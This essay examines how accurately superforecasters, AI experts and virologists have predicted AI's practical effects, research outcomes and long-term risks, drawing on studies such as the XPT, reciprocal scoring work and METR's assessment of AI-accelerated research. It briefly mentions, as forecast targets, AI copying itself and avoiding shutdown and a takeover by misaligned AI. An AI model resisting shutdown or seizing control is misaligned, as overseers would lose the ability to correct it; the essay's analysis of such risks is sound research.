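Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, what share of each group of novices would complete all three main tasks within eight weeks.

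| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Five of the 76 novices without AI succeeded, as did four of the 77 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, chance affects the results, but it doesn't fully account for the forecasters' errors. If the superforecasters' 16% had been right, the probability of four or fewer successes in the AI group would have been only about 0.4%.

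As Parry and colleagues report, the superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately. But the virologists' largest mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

The two groups were almost equally far off about the difference AI would make. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differ by 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters' by 8. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected AI to raise it by only a third. This comparison is approximate, because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median expected difference. The superforecasters were better at predicting how novices would perform, but the evidence that they were better at predicting AI's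 effect is weak.

Even the ranking on success rates is uncertain. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples, so there is a fair chance that other forecasters from the same backgrounds would have finished in a different order. A broader score based on 12 questions also favours the superforecasters, who took 10 of the top 15 places. Biosecurity experts took the other five, and virologists took none.

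Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. They now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030, down from the original forecast of 27%. Repeating the trial would show whether the forecasters learned from their mistake or overcorrected.

### Choosing the better research idea

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, could predict which of two new methods would work better. AI researchers might do this well because they constantly see which methods succeed in experiments, whereas developers see AI's effect on their own work only indirectly.

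The study used pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of making a model reason better, with the results removed. The winner was the idea that had done better on more of the benchmarks in the original paper. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Of the researchers, 68% had published on the topic they were judging.

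| Forecaster | Correct answers out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system trained for the task | 29 | 64.4% |
| Expected from guessing | 22.5 | 50.0% |

The researchers' majority vote did no better than chance. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected if five people guessed at random. Wen and colleagues point out that 75.1% is close to the level of agreement between conference reviewers.

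Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers, who got 60% right, after seeing who had done best on the same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The 60% therefore gives no reason to think that a few of the researchers had a special talent for the task.

Forty-five pairs are too few to rule out modest skill. A group whose true accuracy was 60% could still get only 22 right. The pairs also came from a subset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging, and nine minutes is much less time than researchers would spend before committing months to an idea. The result is strong evidence that experts can't reliably pick the better idea from a short description, but weaker evidence that their judgement is worthless.

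The AI system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 pairs right, seven more than the researchers' vote, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence of skill. The scoring was also stricter for the system, which had to choose the same idea regardless of which came first.

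Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, so it could not have come across the answers. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this test supports the main result but is not conclusive.

GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% on the full set before the extra training. The 6,000 pairs let it practice with the right answers, whereas researchers read about many successful ideas but seldom record a prediction and then check it. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work often misled the researchers. Practice with quick feedback might help people too, but the study didn't test this.

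*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains language models on the same task, using pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards and asking which scored higher on a given benchmark. The paper assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. The researchers tested by Wen and colleagues scored close to chance, which gives that assumption little support, at least for quick judgements.

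### Which way the errors went

Forecasters expected AI to save experienced developers time and to help novices in the laboratory, but the measured benefit was smaller than they expected or absent. They also expected that AI would not match virologists on a test until after 2030, but it did so in 2025. Biosecurity experts and superforecasters made both kinds of error.

A likely explanation is that a test score depends almost entirely on the AI system, while practical help also depends on the person using it, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do everything the system can't. Forecasters may underestimate how fast the systems improve and overestimate how much they will help people finish work. If so, making every forecast about AI more cautious would correct the overestimates of practical help but worsen the underestimates of progress.

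The pattern has exceptions. AI Digest's respondents slightly overestimated one benchmark score and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is a practical outcome. Revenue may be an exception because people will pay for a tool that makes work feel easier. Most of the developers in METR's trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

The overestimates also date from a time when the tools were weaker. METR has since investigated Anthropic and judged that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial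 acceleration.

This judgement was based partly on interviews and surveys, not a randomised trial, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The judgement also concerns a company's rate of progress rather than the time one developer saves. But if METR is right, the people who knew most about developers' overconfidence in 2025 expected too little from AI in 2026.

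## Forecasts whose outcomes are decades away

The most quoted figures from AI surveys are the chance of a catastrophe and the date of AGI, and nobody can score either yet. Anyone deciding whose figures to believe needs a substitute for a track record. Researchers have tried accuracy on questions that have already resolved, skill at predicting what other forecasters will say, and whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other.

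The choice matters because the groups disagree so widely. Hadshar gives these XPT medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
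| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but there will be only one outcome to check their forecasts against. To reject a 3% estimate at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about a hundred independent risks of that size, none of which came true, and no such set of risks exists.

### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

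The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants whose two-year forecasts were accurate held similar views about long-term risk to those whose forecasts were inaccurate, so neither the worried nor the unworried have a clearly better record. This doesn't show that good short-term forecasters are bad at forecasting eighty years ahead, since nobody knows whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

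The result rules out a strong link between participants' scores and their views on risk. If the institute had scores for all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. But 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, especially when many concern unlikely events that almost everyone got right. If lasting differences in skill explained 30% of the variation in scores (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.28 between skill and views on risk would show up as only 0.15. Better forecasters could therefore be somewhat more or somewhat less worried than others without the XPT detecting it.

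Few of the 38 questions concerned AI. On the four clearest AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI, but all four outcomes depended on the same advance in language models. AI Digest's survey also found no clear link between how accurately respondents forecast and how soon they expected human-level AI.

More results in 2030 may not settle much. In a follow-up to the XPT, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

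The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates for 2100 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even if one side forecast AI in 2030 much better than the other, both would still have little reason to change their estimates for 2100.

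### Predicting other people's answers

For its long-range questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records.
2. Divide them into groups that work independently.
3. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other group.
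4. Pay larger prizes to those who come closer to that median.

Forecasters can learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100, if they are scored on how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If they expect that group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median should be to work out the right answer themselves.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna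 always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer, only the careful estimate makes sense.

That belief is a large assumption. In the formal version, each forecaster receives an *unbiased signal*, an estimate of the truth whose errors average out to zero. Forecasters care about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. Their best answer is then:

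forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

If forecasters' signals are unbiased, each forecaster's estimate of the truth is also their best guess of what the others will say, so their best strategy is to report it honestly. But suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 10% and expects everyone else to say 1% because they share a mistake. If she gives matching the others nine times as much weight as being right, her best answer is (1 × 10% + 9 × 1%) / 10, or 1.9%, so the prize has led her to hide most of what she knows. If nobody notices the mistake, they will all predict each other accurately and win prizes for the same wrong answer.

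The XPT avoided the first problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. But the reciprocal score depended only on those predictions, so it didn't directly reward people for improving their own forecasts.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict checkable outcomes.

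The main experimental evidence comes from a June 2021 study in which Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about outcomes less than four weeks away, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. Judged by their median forecasts, the participants who predicted the panel were about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a measure that used their full forecast ranges, those who predicted the panel did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

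*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel, not one another's. The superforecasters on that panel competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had a good reason to seek the truth. Neither group has that incentive on a question about 2100. The experiment therefore shows that predicting the answers of careful forecasters can make other people more careful, but not that the method works when no answer can be checked for decades.

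In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. Hadshar reports these medians for AI causing extinction by 2100:

| Group | Everyone | Top fifth by reciprocal score | People in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 16 |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 5 |

If the people who best predict others' answers are also the most accurate about the distant future, the lower estimates are more likely to be right. Hadshar and the institute consider that plausible but unproven. The experts' figure of 0.24% is the median of only five people's answers. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with a low estimate would find it easier to guess the superforecasters' answers. This tendency can't fully explain the pattern, because the top superforecasters gave estimates well below their own group's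 median. But participants' accuracy on resolved questions had no similar link with their views on risk, which weakens the case for using reciprocal scores as a substitute for accuracy.

Predicting other people's answers is especially tempting when people may never agree on the outcome. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people when computers capable of subjective experience would exist. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many participants expected society to disagree about whether such computers had experiences, so even if they existed, people might not agree on whose forecasts were right.

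Caviola and Saad also asked participants to forecast their peers' answers about timing. Forecasting these answers accurately shows that someone understands the group surveyed, but that group may not be typical even of specialists. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and say they probably included too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

Caviola and Saad's survey also can't show whether experts differ from non-experts. Only four participants said they had no specific expertise, so one or two unusual answers could change that group's median greatly. Caviola and Saad add that these four showed a strong understanding of the subject, which makes them a poor substitute for the public.

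### Do the probabilities fit together?

We can check forecasts for contradictions before the outcome is known, since contradictory probabilities can't all be right. For example, an event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2050, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. AI researchers gave inconsistent forecasts when they predicted that all occupations would be automated 69 years later than all tasks.

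The extinction estimates that fell a millionfold when a survey asked for odds instead of percentages came from members of the public, not the XPT's forecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most experts had already considered the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would transform their estimates. Without the same experiment on experts and superforecasters, we can't tell how much of their disagreement about extinction depends on the percentage format.

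Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, allow a harder test of consistency. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did. Together, these forecasts contribute 0.13% (0.13 × 1%) to the total risk. During the tournament, the same superforecasters had put the overall risk at 0.225%. That leaves 0.095 percentage points for futures without AGI by 2070, which means a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by then. These figures are consistent, although the medians of separate questions need not follow the same rules as one person's answers.

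According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, defined as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. But when the institute put the superforecasters' own forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic progress into a model by Ajeya Cotra, the result was about 35%.

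The superforecasters may have rejected Cotra's model, so this isn't a strict contradiction. But the comparison splits a distant forecast into parts that we can check sooner. By the time of the summary, estimates of hardware costs were already outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's forecast was closer, though also wrong.

Two groups can each hold a consistent view of AI's future even though at least one of them is wrong. In the follow-up to the XPT, the sceptics put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the worried group at 88%. The two groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being. They disagreed mainly about how soon. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected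 it in 2045.

Agreement between groups can be misleading too. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters gave these dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, a typical expert's chance of AGI by 2050 would be about 40% (0.5 × 0.8), so their even-odds date would be later.

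The three-year gap shows that the groups think alike, but both could still be wrong. They follow much of the same news and may share the same mistaken assumptions. For example, the XPT's experts and superforecasters both thought that Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely. Forecasters may choose 2050 partly because a round number in the middle of the century is an easy answer when they have little evidence. Caviola and Saad's participants also gave even odds by 2050, and Caviola and Saad cite an earlier survey in which both AI researchers and the US public chose 2050 for AI with subjective experience.

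### Superforecasters or AI specialists?

The main reason to trust superforecasters is their measured skill. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) estimate that superforecasters who correctly flag half of the events that happen will wrongly flag about 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters also have less professional stake in whether AI proves important. In the follow-up, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried participants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the sceptics' low estimates.

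But this skill was measured on a different kind of question. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors had attacked the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments had never been meant for this, since the organisers chose near-term events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. They accept that the benefits of superforecasting methods probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. A record on the tournament questions is therefore little help in judging whether 0.38% should have been 3%.

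People with good forecasting records don't agree with one another either. A commenter on the XPT summary noted that 13 forecasters from Samotsvety had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Their question differs from the XPT's, and a takeover might not kill anyone, but the gap is too large to suggest that skilled forecasters converge on one answer.

AI specialists' forecasts deserve more weight if the outcome depends on technical questions, such as whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals. The sceptics in the follow-up tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. That assumption works well for most political questions, but it would fail badly if AI brought an abrupt change. Specialists may see such a change coming sooner. The XPT's AI experts expected faster progress on benchmarks than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate.

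However, the chance of extinction also depends on how governments respond and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and knowledge of machine learning is little help with either. Specialists who study AI risk may also have chosen the field because they were already worried. The follow-up's worried experts came through referrals from its funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so their 20% estimate isn't the view of AI specialists in general. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk, which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't settle these questions.

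Most AI practitioners can't fully rely on either argument, because they usually have no forecasting record, and knowing how to use today's systems is very different from understanding how future systems might behave or how society would respond.

For some decisions, which group to believe matters less than the size of their disagreement suggests. When the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. One sceptic in the follow-up argued that policies should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high.
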